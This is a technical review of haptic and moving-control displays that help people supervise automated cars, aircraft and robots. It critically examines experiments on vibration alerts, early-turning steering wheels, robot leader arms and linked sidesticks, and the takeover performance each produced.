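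The pilots in this experiment came much closer to supervising automation than Hameed's students did, but they only had to notice mode changes, which can be correct, rather than detect errors. The experimenters caused the changes, and the simulator registered every one. The results don't show that the pilots would have recognised a wrong mode sooner or corrected it.

Unlike most alerts, wrist vibration that signals uncommanded mode changes does not require the system to detect an error. It needs only the autopilot's current mode and whether the pilot commanded the change. If the autopilot wrongly switches from holding altitude to descending, the pilot feels a vibration even though no device has identified the change as wrong. The pilot also feels a vibration, with no useful information in it, for harmless changes such as levelling off at the altitude the pilot selected. Vibration on mode changes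 does not help when the autopilot stays in the correct mode but flies badly.

### Reminders to check another task

A supervisor watching several systems has to remember to check each one, and a vibration can provide the reminder. *Interruption Management* (Hopp, Smith and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of this with 61 students. Their main task was to watch aircraft on a radar screen and respond to hostile ones, which took about 31 mouse clicks a minute in a sample of trials. From time to time, a question about two gauges appeared on one of two side screens, which were slightly behind the student and out of sight.

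Twenty-nine students wore a vest that buzzed for about a second on the left or right shoulder when a question appeared on that side. The other 32 had to remember to look. Students with the vest attempted 94% of the questions, compared with 86% for the others, and took an average of 5.92 seconds to answer correctly, compared with 6.74 seconds. They were about as accurate on the questions, did no worse at the radar task, and didn't report a higher workload.

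The students without the vest received no signal, so the experiment shows only that a reminder helps. A tone might have worked as well as vibration. The saving of 0.8 seconds also looks small, given that the students without the vest had to turn round to find out there was a question. One reason may be that most of the vest wearers (71%) said they usually finished what they were doing before they switched. That is good if the interruption is a gauge question, but dangerous if a robot is about to hit someone. A designer who uses vibration for both would need to make the urgent signal clearly different.

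The gauge questions were planned, and the vest buzzed for every one, so participants had no reason to doubt the signal or to keep checking the side screens when the vest was still.

### Takeover requests through the seat

In *Supporting the changing driver's task*, 37 drivers at the University of Twente supervised a simulated traffic-jam system. It steered and followed the car ahead at up to about 50 km/h. The drivers could read news or choose music on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety. Each driver tried three sets of signals:

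| Set | Signal to pay attention | Signal to take over |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beep | Rattling sound |
| B | Same as A, with an icon behind the steering wheel | Same as A, with an icon behind the steering wheel |
| C | Same as A, with yellow lights around the windscreen or side windows | Same as A, with red lights and two 0.6-second vibrations at the front of the seat |

In two of the scenarios, the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision when either the car ahead braked harder than the system could handle or another car cut in close and braked. Drivers crashed in 10 of 49 cases (20.4%) with set C, which Van den Beukel and colleagues had expected to help most, compared with 7 of 48 (14.6%) with set A and 6 of 47 (12.8%) with set B.

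The differences were not significant. If each case is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for set C compared with set A runs from about 9 percentage points fewer crashes to about 21 points more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that vibration is dangerous, and it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. It also can't isolate the effect of vibration, because the seat always vibrated together with the red lights and the sound.

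Even so, van den Beukel and colleagues had reason to suspect that set C was too intense. Twenty-one drivers found something unpleasant about how it attracted attention, and there were five reports of fright during the test. The drivers had not tried the signals beforehand, so they first felt the vibration in an emergency, together with a rattle and a red light. More than half still preferred set C to the others, which suggests that preferences are a poor guide to how well a warning works.

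In another scenario, the car ahead left the lane and the system asked the driver to take over, but there was no immediate danger. Drivers took 5.3 seconds on average to press the accelerator with set C and 4.3 seconds with set A, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The designers had put the motors at the front of the seat to prompt an action such as braking. In this scenario the driver needed to keep the car moving, so the vibration may have prompted the wrong response. Any takeover request that suggests a particular action carries this risk, because the right action depends on the situation.

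Set C's one clear success did not involve vibration. At a motorway merge, drivers noticed a hazard warning in 83% of cases with the lights alone and in 41% with the icon alone. The study is better evidence for lights that point towards a hazard than for vibrating seats.

A seat can also convey useful information before the takeover. Pandey describes an experiment by Telpaz and colleagues (2017) in which the seat showed drivers where vehicles were approaching from behind. These drivers reacted faster and more efficiently when they had to change lanes immediately after taking control. They also checked their mirrors more systematically.

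In every takeover scenario at Twente, the simulated system detected that it had reached a limit and gave a warning, so none of the scenarios was a silent failure. The crash results provide some evidence about correcting errors as well as noticing them, which most vibration studies do not, but only for errors that set off an alert.

### Road conditions for occupied drivers

In a 2021 thesis that appeared online only in 2026, Pandey tested whether vibrations could keep drivers informed about the road while they were busy with a phone game. The analysis covered 134 students, who sat in front of a recorded drive that simulated a Level 4 car, which can drive itself within set conditions. In half of the conditions, two motors on the upper arm produced five different vibrations, one each for an accident, a traffic jam, road construction, an animal on the road and a closed road.

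The codes were arbitrary, so people had to learn them. In a preliminary test with 14 other students, the average recognition rate for seven vibrations on the chosen device was about 80%. Pandey dropped the two vibrations that students recognised least well across both devices tested, which raised the rate to about 86%. In the main experiment, students spent ten minutes learning the remaining five and then took a recognition test.

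Students who felt the vibrations identified an average of 4.33 of the five road conditions, compared with 3.25 for students without them. They looked up from the game less often and played it about as well. They also gave the device good satisfaction scores.

However, the two groups answered from different evidence. With vibration, the cue came 25 seconds before the road condition, and the screen went blank five seconds later. These students could answer correctly just by remembering what the buzz meant. Students without vibration saw the road until one second before the car reacted, but had to look up from the game at the right time. The result shows that people can remember five vibrations for a short time after training, but not that they understood the road better or would remember the code a month later.

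The experiment included no takeovers and no automation errors. A car that can announce a road closure already has information about it, so it could also slow down or choose another route. The drop in glances could be harmful in a car that needs supervision, because the driver would be less likely to see a problem that the car has missed.

### Anaesthesia and continuous vibration

Anaesthetists also have to divide their attention, between the patient and a monitor that may be behind them. Sound is not an easy solution, because intensive-care nurses may hear as many as 700 alarms per patient per day. A vibration can alert the one clinician who needs it without adding to the noise.

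Two studies in the review by Andrade and colleagues show how a busy workplace affects detection. In one, 15 anaesthetists and trainees wore a belt with four motors that could send 16 different messages. They missed 2% of the messages under low workload and 17% under high workload. In the other, 17 anaesthetists wore the belt during real operations on children. They decoded 81% of 530 alerts and identified 89.5% correctly. If the second figure is a share of the alerts they decoded, they understood about 72% of all alerts. The near-perfect detection in Hameed's experiment is therefore not a reliable guide to detection during a working day. Six of the 17 anaesthetists also said they could not wear the belt for a full day.

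More elaborate patterns can be easier to learn but slower to use. Barralon and colleagues compared a vibrating belt to a row of motors along the spine. The spine motors traced the first letter of each vital sign's name, and people learned these patterns more easily than the belt's. But a message took an average of 4.3 seconds on the spine and 1.3 seconds on the belt, and people responded sooner with the belt.

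Most of these displays are alarms, which stay off until a vital sign changes by a set amount. Ferris and Sarter (2011) compared an alarm with a continuous vibration that kept the anaesthetist informed about three vital signs. They also tested a hybrid of the two. Sixteen anaesthetists worked through scenarios of at least 50 tasks each while keeping the patient's vital signs within acceptable limits. Andrade and colleagues give the average time they took to detect a change:

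| Display | Time to detect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary patient monitor | 56.4 s |
| Vibration alarm | 28.1 s |
| Continuous vibration | 26.8 s |
| Hybrid | 14 s |

The vibration displays also shortened the time needed to correct the problem. This makes the study unusually useful, because responding faster to a buzz would help little if the anaesthetist then took longer to decide what to do. Continuous vibration alone was hardly better than the alarm. The hybrid may have done better because its alarm drew attention to a change and its continuous vibration showed what was happening, but these averages can't confirm this.

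The anaesthetists felt that the alarm and the ordinary monitor supported their multitasking better than the hybrid did. They found the continuous and hybrid displays uncomfortable. Motors that run all the time may also dull the skin's sensitivity, so a trial of a few scenarios is weak evidence of how the displays would perform over a ten-hour shift.

The problems in this experiment were changes in a patient, not automation errors. Like other continuous displays, this one could in principle reveal automation errors that no detector recognises. But blood pressure can drift for a minute before anyone has to act, while a steering error may leave less than two seconds. That is too short for a driver to wait for a coded vibration to finish and then work out which way the car is steering.

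## Controls that move with the automation's commands

When a steering wheel turns with the automation's commands, the driver can feel which way the car is steering without learning a code. Linked sidesticks in aircraft similarly let each pilot feel the other's inputs.

### Why the command comes before its result

A car's sideways position is roughly its steering angle integrated twice over time, because the angle sets how fast the heading changes and the heading sets how fast the car moves sideways. The position therefore lags behind the steering, so a supervisor who feels the wheel move can notice a steering change sooner than one who watches the car's position.

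At a constant speed, a car's sideways acceleration is roughly proportional to its steering angle, so a supervisor who could see that acceleration immediately could infer the steering command. People judge acceleration poorly by eye, but a driver in the car can also feel it. Someone supervising from a desk cannot, so they may gain more from a steering wheel that moves with the automation's commands.

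Wind can make the command misleading. If a gust pushes the car to the right, the automation has to steer left to keep it straight. A supervisor who feels the wheel turn without noticing the gust may mistake a good correction for an error.

### Estimating the target from the command

Gilbert and colleagues modelled the value of the command in a simpler task, where an operator uses a joystick (position *u*) to keep a cursor (position *y*) on a moving target (position *r*). The joystick sets the cursor's speed, so the cursor's position is the integral of the joystick's position. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, and write this one as 1/*s*.

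The operator sees the gap between target and cursor and, after a delay τ, moves the joystick in proportion to it:

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ[*r*(*t* − τ) − *y*(*t* − τ)]

The gain *K*ₚ sets how strongly the operator responds to a gap of a given size. This operator model is a form of McRuer's crossover model, which describes how people track a moving target. Gilbert and colleagues used a delay of 0.14 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4.3 radians per second, which makes the gain 4.3 per second for this plant.

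Now suppose a supervisor wants to know what the operator is tracking. If the supervisor sees only the cursor, the model assumes that their best guess is the cursor's own position, so the estimate *r̂* equals *y*. A supervisor who also knows the command can use:

*r̂*(*t*) = *u*(*t*)/*K*ₚ + *y*(*t*)

Substituting the operator's rule for *u* gives:

*r̂*(*t*) = *r*(*t* − τ) + *y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)

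The estimate is the target's position 0.14 seconds ago plus the distance the cursor has moved since. If the cursor is moving at the same speed as the target, that distance exactly makes up for the delay.

For example, suppose the cursor is at rest and the operator switches to a stationary target 1 cm to its right. After 0.14 seconds, the joystick moves to a position that drives the cursor at 4.3 cm per second. Dividing this speed by the gain gives 1 cm, the distance to the target, so a supervisor who could read the joystick perfectly would know the new target at once. The cursor takes another 0.12 seconds to get halfway to the target.

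Gilbert and colleagues describe the command as 90° ahead of the output. If the joystick moves as cos(ω*t*), the cursor's position follows sin(ω*t*)/ω, which peaks a quarter of a cycle later, or half a second for a movement that repeats every two seconds. However, the supervisor does not learn the target half a second sooner, because the operator's own delay remains and estimating the target requires both the command and the cursor's position.

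A little more algebra shows how much the command helps. Let *e* = *r* − *y* be the gap between target and cursor. Without the command, the supervisor's error is the whole gap. With it, the error is:

*r*(*t*) − *r̂*(*t*) = *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − τ)

This is only the change in the gap over the last 0.14 seconds. If the target swings back and forth at a frequency *f*, the error with the command is 2 sin(π*f*τ) times the error without it:

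| Time for one full swing of the target | Error with the command, as a share of the error without it |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 22% |
| 2 s | 44% |
| 1 s | 85% |
| 0.5 s | 154% |

The command is most useful when the target moves slowly. When the target swings more than about 1.2 times per second, the command makes the estimate worse, because the gap changes too much during the operator's delay. Gilbert and colleagues simulated a target whose movement combined several frequencies. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 0.66 without the command and 0.46 with it, a reduction of 30%.

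This comparison favors the command because the model assumes that a supervisor without it uses only the cursor's position. In this task the joystick's position corresponds to the cursor's speed, so a supervisor who could judge that speed perfectly by eye would gain nothing from the joystick. The 30% is therefore the value of knowing the cursor's speed, whether by sight or by feel. The command should add more in a car, where it corresponds to acceleration.

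The supervisor also needs to know the gain. A supervisor who assumes half the true gain will judge the target to be twice as far from the cursor as the command implies. Practice at the controls teaches people how a vehicle responds, but not necessarily how strongly the automation responds to a gap.

To catch an error, the supervisor has to compare the estimated target with where the vehicle should be going. If a lane-keeping system follows the wrong marking, for example, the estimated target lies outside the lane.

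### Two joysticks and three targets

Gilbert and colleagues gave an operator and a supervisor identical joysticks on sliding rails. A bar could join the joysticks so that they moved together. The operator, a human standing in for automation, followed a single white target on one screen. The supervisor's screen showed the same cursor and three coloured targets, and the supervisor had to press a key to identify which target the operator was following.

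The operator's target switched from one path to another only when the two were close together and moving at similar speeds, so no sudden jump revealed the switch. In one recorded stretch, the target switched four times in under nine seconds.

Ten people aged 20 to 26 took part in 90-second trials under three conditions. With no command, the bar was off and the supervisor's joystick stayed still. With a visible command, the supervisor watched the joystick move but didn't touch it. With a felt command, the supervisor rested a hand on the joystick and let it move the hand. White noise in headphones covered the sound of the operator's joystick.

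Accuracy was the share of the trial during which the supervisor's choice matched the operator's target. Delay was the time shift that best aligned the records of choices and targets.

| | No command | Visible command | Felt command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
| Operator's tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

Gilbert and colleagues report only one significant difference between two conditions. Accuracy differed between the felt and the visible command by about three seconds of correct answers in a 90-second trial. The overall test of accuracy barely reached significance, with an *F* of 3.56 against a threshold of about 3.55.

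That comparison is better evidence about how to display the command than about whether to display it. Accuracy was lowest with the visible command, and participants said they had either ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting. They had to look away from the targets to see it, so an arrow beside the cursor might have worked better. They had also practised with the felt command before the experiment, but not with the visible one. A designer deciding whether to add a moving control needs a comparison with no command at all. In that comparison, the felt command improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and reduced delay by 0.11 seconds, but neither difference was reported as significant.

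The operator's performance also makes the results harder to interpret. Joining the joysticks added weight, and the supervisor's resting hand added resistance, so the operator's tracking error was 27% larger with the felt command than with none. Gilbert and colleagues found that the operator's error strongly affected the supervisors' performance (correlation 0.87). The felt command may therefore be more useful than the results suggest, since participants did slightly better with it even though the operator did worse. But the operator's error was 7% smaller with the felt command than with the visible one, which could explain part of the only significant result.

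The operator made ordinary tracking errors, but the researchers introduced no faults for the supervisors to catch. Participants identified the operator's target, a step towards recognising a wrong one, but didn't have to judge whether the operator should be following it. They also expected a switch every few seconds, unlike someone supervising reliable automation.

Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace the human operator with a motor, and expected stronger effects. The motor would remove the differences in tracking error, at least if it were strong enough that the weight of a hand didn't affect its movement. It is unclear whether they have published results from this version. A University of Michigan doctoral defence notice lists a study of passive haptic feedback for improving takeover performance, but gives no results.

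### A steering wheel that turns early

Automated cars usually plan their steering a few seconds ahead, so a steering wheel can show a command before the car carries it out. For *Looking Ahead* (2017), Johns, Mok and colleagues built a simulated car whose steering wheel turned one second before its road wheels. They chose one second because it was long enough for drivers to notice and short enough for them to connect the wheel's movement with the car's.

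They also built a visual version, in which the steering wheel stayed in line with the road wheels while a pattern of lights around its rim rotated to show where the wheel would be in one second. A control group had neither preview. Sixty drivers with an average age of 43 took part, and the researchers told half to keep their hands on the wheel and half to keep them off.

After about 15 minutes of motorway driving, the automation failed to detect the lane markings and followed another car onto an exit ramp. The researchers had told drivers at the start to stay on the motorway, and an audio message reminded them 12 seconds before the exit. This was a silent failure with a wrong steering command, the type of error that a command display should reveal.

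All but six of the 60 drivers took over. Drivers whose steering wheel moved early switched off the automation an average of 1.12 seconds after the road wheels began to turn, compared with 1.61 seconds for the control group. This difference was significant, but the lights did not produce a significant improvement.

The steering wheel had moved a second before the timing began, so drivers with the preview responded 2.12 seconds after their first cue. The one-second preview saved them only about half a second, perhaps because they didn't notice the movement immediately or waited to be sure what it meant. Half a second still matters in the earlier lane-drift example, where the car reaches the line after 1.9 seconds. A driver who took over after 1.12 seconds would have 0.8 seconds left instead of 0.3.

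The early wheel also helped drivers correct the error. At the furthest point of the drift, the centre of the car was on average 0.79 m inside the lane boundary, compared with 0.29 m for the control group. A car 1.8 m wide would therefore be 11 cm over the line instead of 61 cm. The difference was borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.05).

These results are good evidence that an early steering movement helps drivers, but weak evidence that the benefit comes from touch. Johns and colleagues expected the physical wheel to work best for drivers who were holding it and the lights to work best for those who weren't, but they found no significant interaction. Drivers with their hands off could see the wheel turn, which may explain some of the benefit. The statistics for takeover time also imply that only 46 drivers were in that analysis, or about eight for each combination of display and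 instruction. With so few drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference due to touch.

There are reasons to expect one at motorway speeds. Johns and colleagues noticed during development that the wheel movement in a lane change was easy to feel but hard to see. A rough calculation shows why. If a car's wheelbase is *L*, its speed *v* and its sideways acceleration *a*, the road wheels need to turn by about *aL*/*v*² radians. The lane-drift example had an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering wheel that turns 15 times as far as the road wheels, this takes:

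| Speed | Turn of the steering wheel | Movement at the rim, 20 cm from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.0° | 21 mm |
| 108 km/h | 1.3° | 4.5 mm |

At 108 km/h, an error that takes the car out of its lane in under two seconds moves the steering wheel's rim by less than half a centimetre. A driver looking at the road would probably not see that, and even a driver holding the wheel might mistake it for one of the small corrections that the automation constantly makes. Johns and colleagues suggest magnifying the movement when nobody is holding the wheel. Magnifying it for a driver who is holding the wheel would make the signal clearer but would mislead the driver about how far to turn the wheel.

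A steering preview shows only what the automation has already planned. It would give no warning if a sensor failed and the car swerved immediately. It also occurs during correct manoeuvres, which might prompt drivers to take over unnecessarily. Sixteen of the 60 drivers intervened at least once during earlier events that the automation was handling correctly, such as lane changes. Johns and colleagues had expected the preview to reduce these interventions, but report no such effect.

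### What goes wrong when the wheels are decoupled

A steering wheel can turn before the road wheels do only if its angle isn't fixed to theirs. Some cars already allow this with steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical connection. But when the driver takes over, the steering wheel and the road wheels may be pointing in different directions.

Suppose the same car is travelling at 50 km/h, one second from a bend with a 50 m radius. The steering wheel has already turned about 46°, but the road wheels still point straight ahead. If the driver takes over then and the road wheels jump to match the steering wheel, the car will be about half a metre off course within half a second. On a motorway curve with a 600 m radius, the difference is only about 4°.

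The prototype moved the road wheels as fast as possible to match the steering wheel. Johns and colleagues feared that the resulting jerk would make takeovers worse. It didn't in their experiment, but the car was travelling straight before the exit and the angles were small, so a takeover just before a sharp bend would be a harder test.

They also considered delaying the driver's steering by one second at first, then gradually removing the delay. This avoids the jerk but could be worse in an emergency. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response may turn it further, making the car turn too much.

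The deeper problem is that a steering wheel has only one angle. In manual driving, this angle is both the driver's input and the car's current steering. A wheel that turns before the car does also has to show what the car will do next. Johns and colleagues warn that mixing these meanings could confuse drivers, which is a reason to show the car's plan somewhere other than the wheel.

In *Human-Robot Shared Planning and Control Through Two-Way Haptic Communication*, Baez tested a soft device on the steering wheel that inflates under the driver's grip to show the automation's plan. The driver can squeeze it to object. In simulator experiments with 30 participants, the device eliminated "steering fights", in which driver and automation push the wheel in different directions. Trust also recovered faster after a run of automation faults than it did with one-way displays. However, the participants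 shared haptic control of the steering with the automation, so the results don't show whether the device would help a supervisor notice an error.

### Leader arms that follow a robot

People who train robots have developed a similar display, mostly for a different reason. They often control a robot with leader arms, which are small copies of the robot's arms. A person moves the leader arms by hand, and the robot copies the movement. They use recordings of these sessions to train a policy, a program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. A person then supervises the policy, takes over when it is about to fail, and adds the correction to the training data.

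Ordinary leader arms stay where the person left them while the policy runs. If the robot has reached into a cupboard and the leader is still by the table, a sudden takeover could make the robot swing its arm out to match. Motors can prevent this by keeping the leader in the same position as the robot.

Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, did this for a mobile robot with two arms. When a person controls the robot, each joint of the leader and the matching joint of the robot behave as if a spring and a damper connected them. Let *L* and *R* be the angles of the leader and robot joints, and *L*′ and *R*′ their speeds:

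*torque on the robot* = *k*(*L* − *R*) + *d*(*L*′ − *R*′)

*torque on the leader* = α*k*(*R* − *L*) + β*d*(*R*′ − *L*′)

The spring's stiffness is *k* and the damper's strength is *d*. The factors α and β scale down what the person feels, so they can sense the robot pushing against something without having to move its full weight. For example, if α is 0.2 and the spring applies 5 newton metres to the robot's joint, it applies 1 newton metre to the leader's joint.

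During autonomous operation the roles reverse. The policy controls the robot, and a stiffer connection makes the leader follow the robot closely. The person can take over at any time by engaging with the leader.

In RoboCopilot, the leader copies the robot's actual position, so it shows the result of the command. If the policy keeps pulling on a locked door, the robot's arm stops and so does the leader. A leader that followed the command could move further than the robot and show that the policy was still pulling.

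*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on household robots, uses leader arms that follow the policy's commands. Its interface, JoyLo+, sends the policy's target angle for each joint to the leader arm's motors 100 times a second. One leader arm for the two-armed robot costs about $1,257 in parts.

Having the leader follow the command probably gives a much shorter extra warning than in a car. These policies specify the positions that the robot's joints should reach, and the joints move there directly. The leader is therefore ahead only by the time the robot takes to catch up, unless something blocks the robot. The quarter-cycle lead in the joystick model came from a command that set speed, so it doesn't apply to an arm that follows position commands closely.

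### Taking over by touch

JoyLo+ has copper electrodes in its grips that detect the operator's hand. Touching a grip starts a takeover without a button press or any movement of the leader. The motors then stop following the policy and only support the leader's weight, so the operator can move it freely.

To keep the sensor from switching back and forth when the operator's grip loosens for a moment, it registers a touch when its reading passes 195 units but a release only when the reading falls below 117. Either change requires three qualifying readings in a row, taken 16 milliseconds apart. After a release, the operator keeps control for another 0.3 seconds on the two-armed robot and 0.5 seconds on a single-armed one. The policy then makes a new plan from wherever the operator has left the robot.

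On the two-armed robot, touching either grip gives the operator control of both arms, the torso, the wheeled base and the grippers. This prevents the policy from driving the base away while the operator corrects an arm. The command then changes gradually from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds:

*command* = (1 − *t*/2) × *policy's command* + (*t*/2) × *operator's command*

Half a second after the takeover, three-quarters of the command still comes from the policy. That may be acceptable for a robot moving a book slowly, but a car that blended its steering this way could cross the lane line before the driver had full control. The single-armed robot switches to the operator's command immediately.

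If touching the grip ends the policy's control, the operator can't hold it to feel what the policy is doing. While the operator is supervising, the moving leader is therefore mainly a visual display, and the joystick experiment suggests that people may ignore a moving control that they can only see. The car in *Looking Ahead* avoided this problem by requiring a certain turning force before the driver took over, so the driver could rest their hands on the wheel and feel it move. A robot's grip could similarly distinguish a light hold from a firm squeeze, though this would make takeovers a little slower or less certain.

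### Earlier detection and smoother takeover

Smooth takeovers don't require a moving control. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robot hands with many joints, where a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's at takeover can make the robot drop what it is holding. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed, copying the operator's hand directly makes the robot open its fingers. They call this a "gesture jump".

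Their solution is to copy only how the operator's fingers move after the takeover. If the operator's hand stays still, so does the robot's. Compared with direct control, this reduced jitter at takeover by 99.8% and grip failures by 87.5%. The operator wore motion-tracking gloves and took over with a foot pedal, so didn't need a motorised leader. A smooth takeover with a leader arm is therefore not evidence that the leader helped anyone notice an error. This method would work less well for a steering wheel, because a driver who took over with the wheel turned 46° would have to hold it at that angle to drive straight.

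Of the systems described here, only the early steering wheel was tested for how soon supervisors responded to an automation error. Wu and colleagues measured how often the trained robot succeeded and how much of the training data came from human control. Ai and colleagues report that the time operators spent in control fell by 72% over four rounds of training. The drop mainly reflects a better policy, since operators have less to correct when the robot makes fewer mistakes.

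The time spent in control also depends on the operator. When three people trained a robot to hang up mugs, one controlled it for 35% of the first round and the other two for about 16%. That person may have noticed problems sooner, made longer corrections or trusted the robot less. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record when each error began as well as when the operator touched the grip. The start of an error is easy to record when a simulated car takes the wrong exit at a set moment, but harder when a robot's hand gradually closes in the wrong place.

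## What linked and moving controls do for monitoring pilots

Before the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, airline pilots could feel each other's commands because their controls moved together. The A320's two sticks move separately, as do those in many later airliners. Researchers can therefore use simulators and accident records to compare supervisors who feel the operator's commands with supervisors who don't.

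### Linked columns, passive sidesticks and active sidesticks

On a Boeing 737, a rod joins the captain's control column to the first officer's. When one pilot pulls back to raise the nose, the other column moves back too. The autopilot also moves the columns, so a pilot with a hand on one can feel the autopilot's commands as well as the other pilot's.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The controls no longer need a mechanical connection to those surfaces or to each other. Airbus replaced the column with a passive sidestick, a short stick with only springs and dampers inside. When one pilot moves a stick, the other stick stays still, and neither moves when the autopilot is flying. The sticks are at the outer edges of the cockpit and tilt through a small angle, so pilots can hardly see each other's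 movements.

Fly-by-wire aircraft can still have moving controls. The Boeing 777 is fly-by-wire, but motors move its columns to match the autopilot's commands. An active sidestick also contains motors, so computers can make two sticks move together as if a rod joined them.

*The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance* (Wolfert, 2024) lists three aircraft with active sidesticks: the Gulfstream G500 business jet, the Embraer KC-390 military transport and the Irkut MC-21 airliner. In the G500, each stick follows both the other stick and the autopilot. The MC-21's chief test pilot said that active sidesticks make each pilot's inputs evident to the other and allow prompt recovery.

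### Why Airbus left out the link

*Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, by Uehara and Niedermeier of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives Airbus's reasons for using unlinked sidesticks. A single failure in a mechanical link could affect both sticks, so the aircraft would need a way to separate them. A link would also add friction, looseness and inertia. Sidesticks in general save weight, simplify maintenance and give pilots a better view of the instruments.

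If the sticks aren't linked, both pilots can give commands at once without knowing it. Airbus's computers add the two inputs, up to the equivalent of one full stick movement. If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs add up to no command. A spoken "dual input" alert warns of simultaneous commands, but more urgent warnings can suppress it. To avoid the conflict, the pilot taking over has to press a button on the stick that cancels the other pilot's inputs. According to Wolfert, British accident investigators have repeatedly found that pilots who take over suddenly don't press the button instinctively and just move the stick.

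In a near-collision at Sydney Airport, the captain of an A320 took over from the first officer to abandon a landing. For 12 seconds, the first officer unknowingly kept making nose-down inputs while the captain commanded nose-up. The investigators thought that if the pilots had felt each other's inputs, they would almost certainly have corrected the problem immediately. Linked controls can therefore help during a takeover, because the pilot being relieved feels the other pilot taking control.

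### What pilots think of the link

Field and Harris (1998) surveyed 157 commercial pilots of fly-by-wire or conventional aircraft in *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages*. They concluded that unlinking the two pilots' controls and no longer having the autopilot move them "may have degraded" communication between the pilots and between pilot and aircraft. Uehara and Niedermeier add that, in this survey, the position of a conventional column gave pilots useful advance cues about how the aircraft would pitch and roll.

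The survey is good evidence that pilots use these cues, but it did not test whether the cues help them catch more errors. The two groups' aircraft also differed in much more than the link, so the pilots' opinions may partly reflect other cockpit features.

### Twelve pilots and replayed landings

Uehara and Niedermeier tested the link in a simulator with 12 pilots, all with at least 500 hours on the A320 family. The simulator had only one active sidestick, so it could not link a flying pilot's stick to a monitoring pilot's. Instead, each participant monitored replays of landings that a test pilot had recorded. In the linked condition, the participant's stick moved as the test pilot's had. An engineer in the other seat made the usual callouts.

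The experiment used five recorded landings. One was normal, two were hard because the test pilot raised the nose too little or not at all before touchdown, and two had the nose too high. Each participant monitored all five with a moving stick and all five with a still one, in random order. Uehara and Niedermeier told participants to keep their left hand or fingertips loosely on the stick, and to take over only below 50 feet, either by pressing the button or by applying force to the stick.

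All 12 participants rated the link at least "useful" for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and 11 rated it at least "useful" for anticipating what the aircraft would do. Nine found it useful for deciding whether to take over, and eight said it reduced the work of monitoring at least moderately. Most did not find the movement annoying, although one said he needed two or three approaches to get used to it.

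But the pilots did not take over sooner with the moving stick. Uehara and Niedermeier compared each pilot's two takeovers in the same bad landing and had usable data for 40 pairs. The pilot took over earlier with the moving stick in 21 pairs and later in 19, about what chance would produce. Wolfert cites their work as evidence that linked sticks lead to faster takeovers, but they found no such effect in this experiment.

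Uehara and Niedermeier's explanation is that the pilots followed their normal procedures with both kinds of stick. In the nose-high landings, for example, they generally watched for the 7.5-degree operating limit. A pilot who felt too much back stick might know the nose was about to rise too far, but still wait for the instruments to confirm it. Several participants said they trusted the instruments and the view outside more than the feel of the stick. None had experience with linked sidesticks, so with practice they might have relied on the stick more.

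### Twenty pilots and a missed flare

Wolfert found a much larger benefit in experiments with 20 airline pilots in an A320 simulator at Coventry University. In most sessions, a retired A320 instructor was the flying pilot and made deliberate mistakes. The participants sat beside him, handled the radio and monitored him. They were told to follow their own airline's procedures and intervene if they thought it necessary.

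In the landing experiment, the flying pilot stopped controlling the aircraft at 50 feet and did not flare. To flare is to pull the stick back just before touchdown, which raises the nose and slows the descent. The aircraft was descending at about 650 feet per minute, so the participant had less than five seconds before it hit the runway. Each participant faced this error once with linked active sidesticks and once with unlinked passive ones. Half used the linked sticks first.

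| | Linked sticks | Unlinked sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Took control | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Took control incorrectly | 0 | 5 |
| Gave a spoken warning | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time left before touchdown at takeover | 1.68 s | 0.56 s |
| Average landing load | 2.05 g | 2.71 g |
| Landings above the 2.6 g limit | 15% | 65% |

The four pilots who did not take over with linked sticks didn't take over with unlinked sticks either. Seven pilots therefore took over only with the link, and none took over only without it. If the link had made no difference, a split this one-sided would have had a 1 in 64 chance of occurring. This is good evidence that linked sticks made pilots more likely to intervene.

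The average times appear to include all 20 participants, with zero seconds left for those who never took over. If so, the pilots who did take over had an average of about 2.1 seconds left with linked sticks and 1.2 seconds with unlinked ones, a difference of about 0.9 seconds rather than 1.1. Wolfert also measured the delay from the moment the aircraft passed 50 feet, which averaged 3.71 seconds with linked sticks and 4.40 seconds with unlinked ones. That difference was not significant.

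Linked sticks also led to gentler corrections. Among the nine pilots who took over both times, the largest backward movement averaged 64% of the stick's range with linked sticks and 88% with unlinked ones. Six of the nine used full deflection with the unlinked sticks, and one landing ended with an engine striking the ground. Participants rated their workload lower with linked sticks, but their overall ratings of situation awareness did not differ significantly.

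### The 90% in the abstract

The thesis's abstract gives different success rates from its results chapter. According to the abstract, participants prevented the hard landing in 90% of cases with linked sticks and 10% with unlinked ones. The results chapter reports 16 takeovers in 20 landings with linked sticks, or 80%. Counting landings at or below 2.6 g instead of takeovers gives 85%.

The abstract's 10% for unlinked sticks doesn't match the counts either. Pilots took over nine times, five of them incorrectly, which leaves four correct takeovers in 20 landings (20%). Seven of the 20 landings (35%) stayed at or below 2.6 g, so at least three were within the limit without a correct takeover. The takeover counts and landing loads are more reliable than the abstract's percentages, and they still favour linked sticks by a wide margin.

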